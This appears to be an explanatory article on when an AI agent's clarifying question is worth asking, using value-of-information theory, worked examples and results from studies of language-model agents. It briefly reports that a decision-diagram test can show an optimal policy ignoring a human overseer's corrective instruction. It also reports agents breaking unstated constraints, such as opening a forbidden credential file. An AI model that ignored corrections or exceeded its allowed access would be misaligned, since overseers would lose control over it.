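# Decision-relevant ambiguity: when a clarifying question can change what an AI agent should do

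## Requests, readings and actions

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks for people, such as booking travel, editing files, and writing and running code. People make requests in ordinary language, which leaves things open, so the agent can either act on its best guess or first ask a clarifying question. A request has decision-relevant ambiguity when it has several plausible interpretations and no single action is best under all of them. Only then is a question worth considering, because if one action is best under every interpretation, an answer cannot improve on it and asking only takes up the person's time.

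Suppose a woman writes to her agent on a Monday, "Book me a flight to London next Friday morning." "Next Friday" could mean the Friday four days away or the one a week later. "Morning" could mean any time before noon or something earlier, say before ten. The agent looks up the flights and finds that on each of the two Fridays only one plane leaves before noon, at 9:15. That flight fits both readings of "morning", so to buy the right ticket, the agent only needs to know which Friday she means.

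A *reading* is one plausible account of what the person who made a request wants, and a request with more than one reading is *ambiguous*. The agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each reading. From her calendar and old messages, it might put the nearer Friday at 70 percent. *Utility* is a number for how good an action is if a given reading is correct. A ticket for the right week scores high, and a ticket for the wrong week scores low, by an amount that depends on the change fee and whether she notices in time. The *best action* is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the agent's belief. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best action without asking is to book the nearer Friday, which will be wrong three times in ten. (An agent nearly always has a best action, even when the ambiguity is harmful.) *Question cost* is the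 time, attention and delay that a question imposes, measured in the same units as utility. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same vocabulary for almost the same request, "book a flight to London", which lacks a budget, a departure time and a layover preference.

### Unclear wording and missing detail

The woman's request also does not mention whether she will check a bag. Researchers often distinguish missing information like this from unclear wording. In *LHAW*, a method for making test tasks by deleting information from complete ones, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a request semantically ambiguous when it has several valid interpretations, each of which may have its own complete answer, and underspecified when it lacks information without which nobody could do the task. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) bases the distinction on what is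 uncertain. An ambiguous request leaves unclear which problem the user means, while an underspecified one poses a clear problem but omits facts needed to solve it. The same paper argues that missing facts are harder to notice. A model can find both meanings of an unclear phrase in the text, but nothing in the text marks an absent fact, and the model can assume a value without any sign that it has done so.

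Evidence is mixed on whether missing or unclear information does more harm. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were either unclear or missing. One task originally asked for an exact line count. The unclear version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing named the file without specifying what to produce. Averaged over five models and four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), missing information lowered success more than unclear information did for goals, context and constraints. Pu and colleagues, who compared ways of removing information using a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, saw a hint of the opposite. A vague phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the phrase might let the agent notice that something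 was missing. Both findings can be right, because Huang and colleagues measured success when nobody answered the agent's questions, and an agent that notices missing information may still have no way to get it.

Both kinds of gap take the same form when an agent is deciding whether to ask. Filling in the missing detail in each plausible way gives a list of readings, such as a flight with a bag and a flight without one. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a paper on question answering, also puts missing components and words with several meanings in one category. The kind of gap doesn't determine whether it matters. If every fare includes a bag, leaving the bag unspecified is as harmless as the loose "morning".

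This account fits less well when the missing piece is a fact about the case rather than the person's wishes. A patient who asks how to treat a symptom may want only one thing, but the right choice may depend on a test that nobody has run. The reasoning about what to do is the same, since the best treatment still varies with the unknown fact, but asking the patient is useless unless the patient knows it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on facts that are suited to a question because one person knows them and neither the request nor the records contain them.

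Economists use the word "ambiguity" differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), it is a property of the information behind a probability estimate: how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether it conflicts. Ellsberg describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a survey of later work, explains that such choices violate the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs. The urn's description has only one reading, whereas "next Friday" would still have two even if a thousand old messages showed that the woman means the nearer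 Friday exactly 70 percent of the time. An agent can face both problems at once, when a request has two readings and the agent has no sound basis for estimating how likely each one is.

### Three judgements

To decide whether to ask a clarifying question, an agent has to judge whether the request has several readings, whether those readings call for different actions, and whether the difference matters enough to justify asking. The flight request shows that one of these conditions can hold without the next. "Morning" has two readings, but both lead to the same ticket. The missing bag has two readings that lead to different purchases, but if she can add a bag later for three pounds more than it costs now, the agent should buy the plain fare without asking. The readings of "next Friday" also lead to different purchases, and here the agent should ask, because a mistake could make her miss the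 trip and answering would take her only a few seconds.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the circumstances as well as the wording of the request. If the agent were 99 percent sure the user meant the nearer Friday, or if the airline let customers cancel for free, the case for asking would be weaker. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, emphasise the user's ability to correct the agent. When users can easily correct an answer afterwards, their agent calculates that asking first is often no better than acting and being corrected.

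Many methods reduce the three judgements to one about uncertainty, and have the agent ask questions until its confidence passes a threshold. Dong and colleagues object that someone has to retune the threshold for each task, because a confidence score doesn't measure the stakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that a question can greatly reduce uncertainty without giving the agent any information relevant to the task. For example, if the agent is evenly split on what "morning" means and leans 70 to 30 on "next Friday", asking wherever its uncertainty is greatest would lead it to start with the useless question about "morning".

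Researchers can test by experiment whether a gap matters, instead of judging it from the wording. Pu and colleagues delete a detail from a task and run agents on the result several times. They call the gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the end states vary, and benign if every run reaches the same successful end state. Of 233 candidates made from simulated office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks. These proportions don't estimate how often gaps matter in ordinary requests, because the method favours details that look important and hard to guess. A gap can also be benign even if its readings require different actions, because the agent may have found the missing detail itself, for example by listing a folder to get a file name.

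### Asking too much and asking too little

An agent that asks too many questions hands work back to the person who delegated it. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay while the work waits for a reply, and loss of trust as drawbacks, and Dong and colleagues mention frustrated users. These effects are plausible, but neither group measured them in people. Pu and colleagues instead measured how much asking questions improved agents' performance, with a second language model playing the user. On a set of tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97 percent of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73 percent. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run, but being able to ask raised task success by the same 32 percentage points for both models.

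Asking readily can still improve results. On software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 again asked in most runs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, while Sonnet asked in 11 percent of runs and stayed at 79 percent. Whether GPT-5.2 asked too many questions depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which nobody had measured.

When an agent asks too little, the person gets work that looks finished but answers a different request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines deep research agents, which search for sources and write up an answer, on queries with key information removed. Most often the agents answered without acknowledging that anything was missing. When they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, which at least gives the reader a chance to catch a mistake. The paper also suggests that agents may have left some gaps unmentioned because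 the missing information was easy enough to guess.

Gaps in instructions about what an agent must not do are worse, because the result can look perfect. In the 20,160 runs of Huang and colleagues, unclear or missing constraints lowered the task completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points compared with full instructions, but they lowered the share of runs that kept within the constraints by 73 points. In one task, an agent can set every directory permission correctly and still fail because it opened a forbidden credential file along the way. The test is harsh because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them, but it is realistic, since people do forget to mention such rules. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would let them complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the violations.

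### From decision analysis to language-model agents

The idea of valuing information by its effect on a choice is much older than AI agents. Its standard source is *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961). Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar by training, had taken over statistics teaching at Harvard Business School when its only statistician retired. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that Schlaifer taught himself from the field's classics and concluded that the study of uncertainty belonged together with business decisions.

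Raiffa and Schlaifer's typical decision maker must choose among several acts, does not know the true state of the world, and can pay for a sample before choosing. For each result the sample might give, they find the act that would then be best, and they average its payoff over the results. The value of the information is the average gain over choosing without the sample. They assign zero value to information that would leave the original choice unchanged. In the flight booking, the question corresponds to the sample, the answer to its result, and the possible readings of the request to the states of the world.

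In "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984), Ronald Howard distinguished the value of information from the amount of uncertainty it removes. He noted that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so losing everything in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract, unsure of both its own costs and its rivals' lowest bid. The possible range of the rival bid is twice as wide as that of the costs, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much. This is because a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing its costs only keeps it from bidding on work that would lose money.

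The value of information has had more than one definition since the 1960s. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility, which it traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer, from the most a decision maker should pay for the information, which it traces to Howard. Recent work on language-model agents mostly uses the gain in utility. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. cite both 1960s sources and have the agent ask only when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of asking.

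Raiffa and Schlaifer relied on the decision maker's intuition to pick the courses of action worth comparing, and on the decision maker's judgement to set the probabilities. In the new agents, a language model instead proposes the readings, assigns a weight to each and predicts how the user would reply, so the calculation can be no better than those guesses. Human guesses were also flawed. When Raiffa and Schlaifer collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists, the ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it about a third of the time.

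## Why a question that cannot change the action is worth nothing

An agent can work out what a question is worth before asking it by comparing how well it expects to do if it acts now with how well it expects to do if it hears the answer first. If it would do the same thing whatever the answer, the two are equal and the question is worth nothing.

### The value of an answer

Write b(r) for the probability that the agent gives to reading r, and U(a, r) for the utility of action a if r is what the person meant. The expected utility of a is then

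EU(a) = Σ b(r) U(a, r), summed over the readings.

The value of acting now, V, is the largest EU(a) among the available actions. Suppose the agent asks a question q and hears the answer y. It revises its belief, which gives each action a new expected utility, EU(a | y), and the largest of these is V(y). The agent can't know beforehand which answer it will hear, so it averages V(y) over the answers, weighting each by its probability P(y). That average is the value after an answer, and the value of information is the difference:

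VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(y) − V, summed over the answers.

Dong and colleagues define it this way and subtract the question cost in a separate step.

In the flight booking example, suppose a ticket for the right Friday scores 10 and a ticket for the wrong one scores 0. If the agent is 70 percent sure she means the nearer Friday, booking it now has an expected score of 7. Asking which Friday she means lets the agent score 10 either way, so the question is worth 3. If the agent instead asks what she means by "morning", it will book the 9:15 on the nearer Friday after either answer and its expected score will still be 7, so that question is worth 0.

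Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the value after an answer, without subtracting V, and then compare it with the value of acting. Howard defines it as the most a person would pay for the answer. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, point out that this price equals the difference in expected utility only for someone who is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payout. The choice of definition doesn't change which questions are worthless, because someone who prefers more money to less will pay for an answer if and only if it raises her expected utility.

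### When the value is zero

A question has zero value exactly when one action stays best after every answer it might get. The proof takes a few lines. Let a₀ be a best action now. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected utility of a₀ after the answer equals its expected utility before, because the agent's revised beliefs average out to its present belief. (An agent that expected its belief in a reading to rise on average should have raised it already.) So V equals the average of EU(a₀ | y), and the value of information becomes

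VoI(q) = Σ P(y) [V(y) − EU(a₀ | y)].

The bracket is what the agent gains by switching from a₀ to the best action after y. It can't be negative, because the agent can always keep a₀. The sum is therefore zero only if the bracket is zero for every possible answer, which means a₀ stays best after each of them. Conversely, if some action is best after every answer, the expected value after asking is the average of that action's expected utility over the answers. This average equals the action's expected utility now, which can't exceed V, so the question adds nothing.

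The formula holds for any action that is best now, including one that is tied for best. So if two actions are tied for best, an answer that makes either of them second-best has positive value. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove the result in this form in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, and their proof also covers agents that can randomise or choose from a continuous range of actions. Their *confidence set* is the set of beliefs under which every action that is best now remains best. Information has value if and only if it has some chance of moving the agent's belief outside that set.

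The formula also shows that a free answer never lowers expected utility, a result that philosophers usually credit to a short 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, retells Good's proof, which works differently. The value of acting now and the value of acting after an answer contain the same terms, but in a different order of operations. An agent that acts now picks one action and then adds up its results over all the answers, while an agent that waits picks an action for each answer before adding up. Choosing separately can't do worse, and it does strictly better unless the agent would choose the same action whatever the answer. Skyrms also found that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages that Ramsey never published.

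Good's proof rests on assumptions that Skyrms makes explicit. One is that finding out doesn't change the situation. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Another assumption is that the decision maker expects to revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, and an agent that would ignore the reply gains nothing by asking.

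The answer doesn't have to be certain. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers observations which only make a proposition more probable. Skyrms then extends the theorem to cases without even that structure, where it needs little more than that the agent regards the coming change of belief as learning. A vague reply from a user can therefore still have value.

The assumption that an agent chooses the best action may fail for agents built on language models, because they usually compare a handful of proposed actions and may miss the best one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose each proposed action has probability at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best, rewards span a range D, and the agent compares K proposals. After an answer, the agent's expected reward is then at most ε + (D − ε)δᴷ below that of the best action. If an agent that always chose the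 best action would gain more than this bound from the answer, the imperfect agent gains from it too. With more proposals the second term shrinks towards zero, but ε remains.

### Perfect information

The most informative question about a request is one whose answer reveals the true reading for certain. Each answer then corresponds to a single reading, and the formula for the value of information turns into the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

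EVPI = Σ b(r) [best utility available under r − U(a₀, r)].

The bracket is the *regret* of a₀ under r, which is how far a₀ falls short of the best action for that reading. Perfect information is therefore worth the expected regret of the best action the agent could take without asking. Because regret is never negative, this value is zero exactly when one action is best under every reading to which the agent gives positive probability. A request that meets this condition has no decision-relevant ambiguity.

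No question about the readings can be worth more than perfect information. After any answer, the agent picks one action for all the readings still in play, and this can't do better than picking the best action for each reading. An agent that finds an action with no regret can therefore drop every question about what the person meant, without evaluating them one by one. A question can still be worthless when perfect information is valuable, as with the flight request, where perfect information is worth 3 and the question about "morning" is worth nothing.

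### Actions that serve every reading

A clarifying question is worth nothing if at least one action is best under every reading, even if the readings disagree about everything else, including which actions come second and how bad the mistakes are. Suppose a manager asks for "last year's sales figures" and could mean the calendar year or the financial year. The agent can send both tables, clearly labelled. If that is as good for her as getting only the right one, then sending both is a best action under each reading, and asking which year she meant is worth nothing.

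Sending both may be slightly worse, since she has to look past a table she doesn't need. Suppose the right table alone scores 10, the wrong one 0 and both together 9. Sending both then has a regret of 1 under each reading, so no question can be worth more than 1. In general, no question can be worth more than the expected regret of the best action, which is no higher than that of any action the agent has thought of. An agent that finds a nearly harmless compromise therefore has little else to calculate.

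A compromise action can also make a weak answer worthless when a definite one would be valuable. De Lara and Gossner give an example with two possible states. One action yields 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, another yields nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second, and a safe action yields 2 in both. If the states are equally likely, the safe action is best. An agent that knew the state would average 2.75, so perfect information is worth 0.75. But the safe action stays best as long as the probability of the second state is between about 33 and 80 percent, so a hesitant reply that moves it from 50 to 40 or 60 percent has no value. An agent that expects a person to answer "the second one, I think" may therefore be right to take the safe action without asking, even though it would have asked someone who knew.

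Many requests allow no such compromise. Booking both Fridays means paying for a ticket that nobody will use, and the agent can't both delete a file and keep it.

### Uncertainty is the wrong measure

Many methods choose questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about which reading is correct. They usually measure this uncertainty as entropy, −Σ b(r) log₂ b(r), in bits. Eight equally likely readings have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can single out one of them.

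Suppose a woman with eight meetings tomorrow tells her agent, "Have the report ready before my meeting." The agent has no idea which meeting she means, and asking would remove all 3 bits of uncertainty. But it can finish the report tonight with no downside, and that is best whichever meeting she means, so the question is worth 0. This holds even though finishing at noon tomorrow would do just as well if she means the last meeting and would be a disaster if she means the first.

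Now suppose she tells it to "delete old backups". Based on her company's usual practice, the agent is 95 percent sure that she means backups older than 30 days. The other 5 percent is the chance that she means backups older than a year, in which case those between 30 days and a year old may be the only copies of something she needs. The uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, less than a tenth of that in the request about the report. The utilities might be as follows.

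| Action | She means 30 days (0.95) | She means a year (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete backups older than 30 days | 10 | −1000 | −40.5 |
| Delete backups older than a year | 6 | 10 | 6.2 |

Without asking, the agent should delete only what is older than a year, although the user probably wants more gone. If it knew what she meant, it would score 10 either way. Asking therefore raises its expected score from 6.2 to 10, so the question about the backups is worth 3.8. Ranking by information gain would put the question about the meeting far ahead of this one, and the agent would waste her attention on a question that can't help.

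The question is worth only 3.8, despite a possible loss of 1000, because the cautious action already avoids that loss. Asking gains the agent 4 points of cleared space in the 95 percent of cases where she did mean 30 days. If the agent could instead move everything older than 30 days to cheap storage, and this scored 9 under either reading, the question would be worth only 1.

Even within one request, a question can be worth more when the agent is less uncertain. If the two readings were equally likely, the uncertainty would be at its maximum of 1 bit, and the question would be worth 2. The question is worth the most, just under 4, when the chance that she means a year is about 0.4 percent. At that probability, the two actions have equal expected utility, and the uncertainty is only about 0.04 bits. An agent that stops asking once it is 99 percent sure would therefore not ask when the question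 is most valuable.

In the bidding example from Howard's "Information Value Theory", learning the rivals' lowest bid is worth 27 times as much to a company as learning its own cost. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25, and it earns 27/96 on average. If it knew its cost c, it would bid 1 + c/2 and earn 28/96 on average. If it knew the rival bid, it would bid just below that whenever the rival bid was above 0.5, the company's expected cost, and earn 54/96 on average. So learning the cost is worth 1/96, and learning the rival bid is worth 27/96. The rival bid's wider range makes it only one bit more uncertain than the cost, which does not indicate so large a difference in value.

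The two measures coincide for one kind of goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues replace the task reward with the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the true reading. The value of acting now is then the negative of the agent's entropy, and the value after an answer is the negative of the entropy it expects to have left. If questions are free and acting itself reveals nothing, the difference between these values is exactly the information gain. Such an agent is like a forecaster who only announces probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability announced for the truth. The best announcement is whatever the forecaster believes, so any change of belief changes the best action and has some value. For an assistant that books flights or deletes files, many changes in belief leave the best action unchanged. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built an agent that pursues the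 logarithmic goal, to compare it with their own.

### Small values and rare changes

A question that has some value may still not be worth asking. In Dong and colleagues' method, the agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each candidate question, asks the one with the largest remainder, and acts once no remainder is positive. If the penalty is half a point, the agent should ask about the backups. If she is asleep, the disk is about to fill, and waiting for her would make the penalty 5 points, it should delete the backups older than a year and tell her in the morning.

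The agent often doesn't need precise probabilities to decide whether to ask. With the utilities in the table, the question about the backups is worth at least 1 point whenever the chance that she means a year is between 0.1 and 75 percent. If asking lowers the score by less than 1 point, the agent should ask anywhere in that range, so its guess of 5 percent could be far off without changing the decision. The utilities matter more. If deleting only the year-old backups scored 9.5 instead of 6 under the 30-day reading, the value of asking at 5 percent would fall from 3.8 points to less than half a point.

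The value of a question is the probability that the answer changes the action, multiplied by the average gain when it does. Either factor can be large while the other is tiny, so the probability alone is not enough to decide whether to ask. In the backup case, the answer has a 95 percent chance of changing the action, and the average gain when it does is 4 points. If the chance that she means a year were 0.1 percent instead, the agent's best action would be to delete everything older than 30 days. The answer would change that action only once in a thousand times, but the gain would then be 1010 points, so the question would still be worth about 1 point. In the flight booking, if she is as likely as not to want a bag, the answer has an even chance of changing the purchase. Adding a bag later costs only £3 more, though, so the question is worth £1.50.

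*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) calculates both the probability that learning a fact would change a decision and the value of learning it. In its example, an engineer must choose one of three systems to protect against a hazard such as a flood. The systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. With expected damage included, the totals are 18.31, 15.84 and 17.12 million, so the middle one is best. The engineer is unsure how strong each system is and how heavy the typical load will be. Learning the typical load would change the choice with probability 0.37, and learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it with probability 0.36. These probabilities are nearly equal, but knowing the load is worth €336,000 and knowing the strength is worth €459,000, because a change of plan saves about €0.9 million on average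 in the first case and €1.3 million in the second.

In the same example, Straub and colleagues give the strengths of the three systems the same standard deviation, so in that sense the engineer is equally uncertain about each. Yet learning the strength of the middle system is worth €81,000, while learning the strength of the most expensive one is worth nothing. Even if the most expensive system never failed, it would cost €17 million, more than the expected total for the middle one. The engineer therefore wouldn't buy the most expensive system, whatever its strength turned out to be.

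De Lara and Gossner distinguish three situations that determine how quickly an answer loses value as it becomes less informative. When one of a few separate actions is clearly best, a slightly informative answer has no value because that action remains best. When two actions are equally good, even a slightly informative answer can decide between them, and its value grows in proportion to how far it moves the agent's belief in the direction that separates them. When the agent is choosing a continuous quantity, such as how much to spend on insurance, the value grows roughly with the square of that movement, because a small shift in belief leads to a small adjustment and an even smaller gain. In this last case, few questions have exactly zero value, but many have too little to justify the interruption.

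### What a diagram can rule out

Sometimes an agent can tell that an unknown isn't worth asking about without estimating any numbers. It can use an *influence diagram*, developed by Howard and colleagues in the 1970s, which is a network with a node for each unknown, each decision and the final utility. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent will know when it decides. Poh and Horvitz prove that learning an unknown has zero value if, once the action is fixed, the unknown is independent of the utility. The two are independent if every path between them in the diagram is blocked. A quantity on a path usually blocks it once the agent knows that quantity. But if two of the path's arrows point into the quantity, it blocks the path until the agent learns that quantity or something it affects.

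*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) illustrates the test with a coin. An agent receives 1 for calling the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so the observation is worth 0.5. Without the arrow from the coin to the reward, the reward depends only on the agent's call, and seeing the coin is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs. The agent can then find its best policy by comparing two fixed calls, instead of four rules for turning what it sees into a call. The paper also applies the test to a human overseer's corrective instruction, with a less welcome result. If the instruction is irrelevant by this test, some optimal policy ignores it.

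For a single decision, an observation can have value only if the decision affects the utility and the observation still carries information about the utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own action. This test is complete, meaning that for any diagram that meets both conditions, some probabilities and payoffs give the observation positive value.

Diagrams can also rank unknowns. Poh and Horvitz prove that if one unknown is relevant to the utility only through a second, and the decision affects neither, then learning the second is worth at least as much as learning the first. Suppose the date of the woman's London meeting matters to the booking only as a clue to which Friday she means. Asking which Friday is then at least as useful, so if the two questions are equally burdensome, the agent has no reason to ask about the meeting first.

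When an agent makes several decisions in a row, an observation may be recognisable as irrelevant only after another irrelevant observation has been removed. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) analyses a procedure that deletes the arrow from an observation to a decision if the observation gives no information about the utilities that decision can still influence. The procedure repeats until no more arrows can be deleted, and the order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Earlier researchers had proved that the deleted observations are worthless. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for observations of facts about the environment. If the arrow from such an observation survives, the observation has positive value for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. Their proof requires that the agent can always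 choose well without knowing which rules it followed earlier, which is true of any agent that remembers all its past observations and actions.

Forgetful agents are harder to analyse. In another example from Carey and colleagues, an agent sees how a coin landed at its first decision, but has forgotten by its second, when it must say which side came up. If it can see its first choice, it can use that choice to record the result and answer correctly every time. Otherwise it is right half the time. Neither of the leading tests could settle whether an agent's record of its own action had value in such a diagram. Carey and colleagues showed that one condition of the more powerful test is necessary, but whether the whole test is complete remained open.

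If an arrow survives, the observation may have value, but it doesn't have to. The requests about the report and the backups have the same diagram, in which the reading and the action both affect the utility, yet the question about the report is worth 0 and the question about the backups is worth 3.8. The diagram can't show that finishing the report tonight suits all eight meetings. To find an action that is best under every reading, the agent has to compare what the actions achieve under each one.

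In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how much an answer could be worth when the payoffs are unknown. They fix the sequence of choices and the probabilities, then look for the non-negative payoffs under which information multiplies the expected result by the most. Their example is a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. The buyer should buy a good car and decline a lemon, but without knowing which it is can be right in only one of the two cases, so an inspection can at most double the expected payoff. For a single choice, the factor cannot exceed the number of different actions that the answers lead to, because always taking the best of those actions already earns at least an equal share of what the agent would earn with the answers. If every answer leads to the same action, the factor is one. For longer sequences of choices,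 Berker and colleagues prove that finding the largest factor is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes manageable when the agent can confuse only a few situations at any point.

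## Detecting ambiguity and judging that a question is worth asking

Most published methods for detecting ambiguity look only for multiple readings. Some systems ask a question whenever they find more than one, without checking whether an answer would change what the agent does.

### Four cases

A request can be ambiguous or not, and an answer can affect the agent's action or not, which gives four combinations.

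| | One action is best whatever the answer | The best action depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Several readings** | "Have the report ready before my meeting", from a woman with eight meetings tomorrow. Finishing tonight suits all of them. | "Book me a flight to London next Friday." The two Fridays need different tickets. |
| **One reading** | "Convert this letter to a PDF." | "Order a new filter for my boiler." She wants the one that fits, but the agent doesn't know which boiler she has. |

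An ambiguity detector distinguishes the rows, but the decision to ask depends on the columns. An agent that asks whenever the detector finds ambiguity will handle the flight and the PDF correctly. It will also bother the woman about her eight meetings and order a filter that may not fit. Even in the right-hand column, asking is worthwhile only if the gain from an answer outweighs the burden of the question.

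The boiler request is clearly worded, but the agent lacks a fact about the woman's house, so a detector that looks for unclear language will pass the request as complete. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software engineering, criticises earlier clarification systems for concentrating on one or a few points of unclear language. A real programming task may lack several facts at once, and the paper looks for the question, among those the user can answer, whose answer would most improve the finished work.

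People seem to consider their other options when deciding whether to ask, at least some of the time. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer was after. When there were eight drinks, participants asked more often if the customer's taste was uncertain. When there were only four, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, and they more often listed all four, which takes little effort and is useful whatever the customer wants.

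In a second experiment, another 120 people rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to instructions like "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Having two possible actions instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and a third possible action added nothing. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet, raised it by only about 4 points. These participants seem to have responded mainly to whether the instruction was ambiguous, perhaps because asking an imaginary question takes no time.

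Tsvilodub and colleagues also fitted models to the choices in the first experiment. In the best-fitting model, the chance of asking rises with the expected regret of the best available answer, which equals the value of perfect information. Versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the effort of a full answer fitted worse.

### Asking a model for a label

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to ask a language model whether a request is ambiguous. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) showed a version of GPT-3 a few questions marked "ambiguous: True" or "ambiguous: False", added a new question, and measured the probability the model gave to "True". If the label was "True", the model asked a clarifying question. They tested this on 200 trivia questions and a vague copy of each, so "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Another model,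 which had seen the full question, answered the clarifying question.

Kuhn and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1 but multiplied it by 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification of a question that was already clear. Asking about an ambiguous question carried no penalty. Their method scored 54.4 percent, against 34.3 for the model's default behaviour and 48.3 for asking every time. Without the penalty, asking every time scored 53.5 and their method 54.8, so nearly all of its advantage over constant asking came from the penalty. Treating every ambiguous input as worth a question does little harm in this test, because nobody could guess who "she" is. It would do more harm with ordinary requests, where a gap may be easy to fill or may not matter.

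Recent models can also apply such labels, but they seldom act on them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) took 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries that annotators had checked for multiple interpretations. Ten models answered the questions in one run and, in a separate run, judged whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then checked the answers for clarifying questions. The results for six of the models follow, as percentages.

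| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
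| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity but hide it, probably because training rewards them for answering. The results clearly show a gap between labelling a question ambiguous and asking about it, but "recognise" overstates how well the models detect ambiguity. GPT-4.1 labelled three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also half of the clear ones, so asking whenever it applied the label would have led to many unnecessary questions. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two groups. The experiment also didn't test whether asking would have improved the answers, so it can't show how many of the unasked questions were worth asking.

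Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked clarifying questions even less often. GPT-4o, for instance, recognized 62 percent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80 percent without the passages. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that a question has an answer, instead of checking them for a second answer. An agent that searches before it acts may miss ambiguity for the same reason.

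### Variety and conflict among answers

Another family of detectors measures how much a model's answers vary, without mentioning ambiguity to the model. These detectors have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, point out that answers can vary even when a question isn't ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Georgia is both a country and an American state, so it gets both Tbilisi and Atlanta. But "Where is the Colosseum?" gets Rome, Italy and Europe, which are all true at once, and "How should I organise my desk?" gets many suggestions that don't exclude each other. A model may also add variety by producing wrong answers, or remove it if it has learned only one of the right ones.

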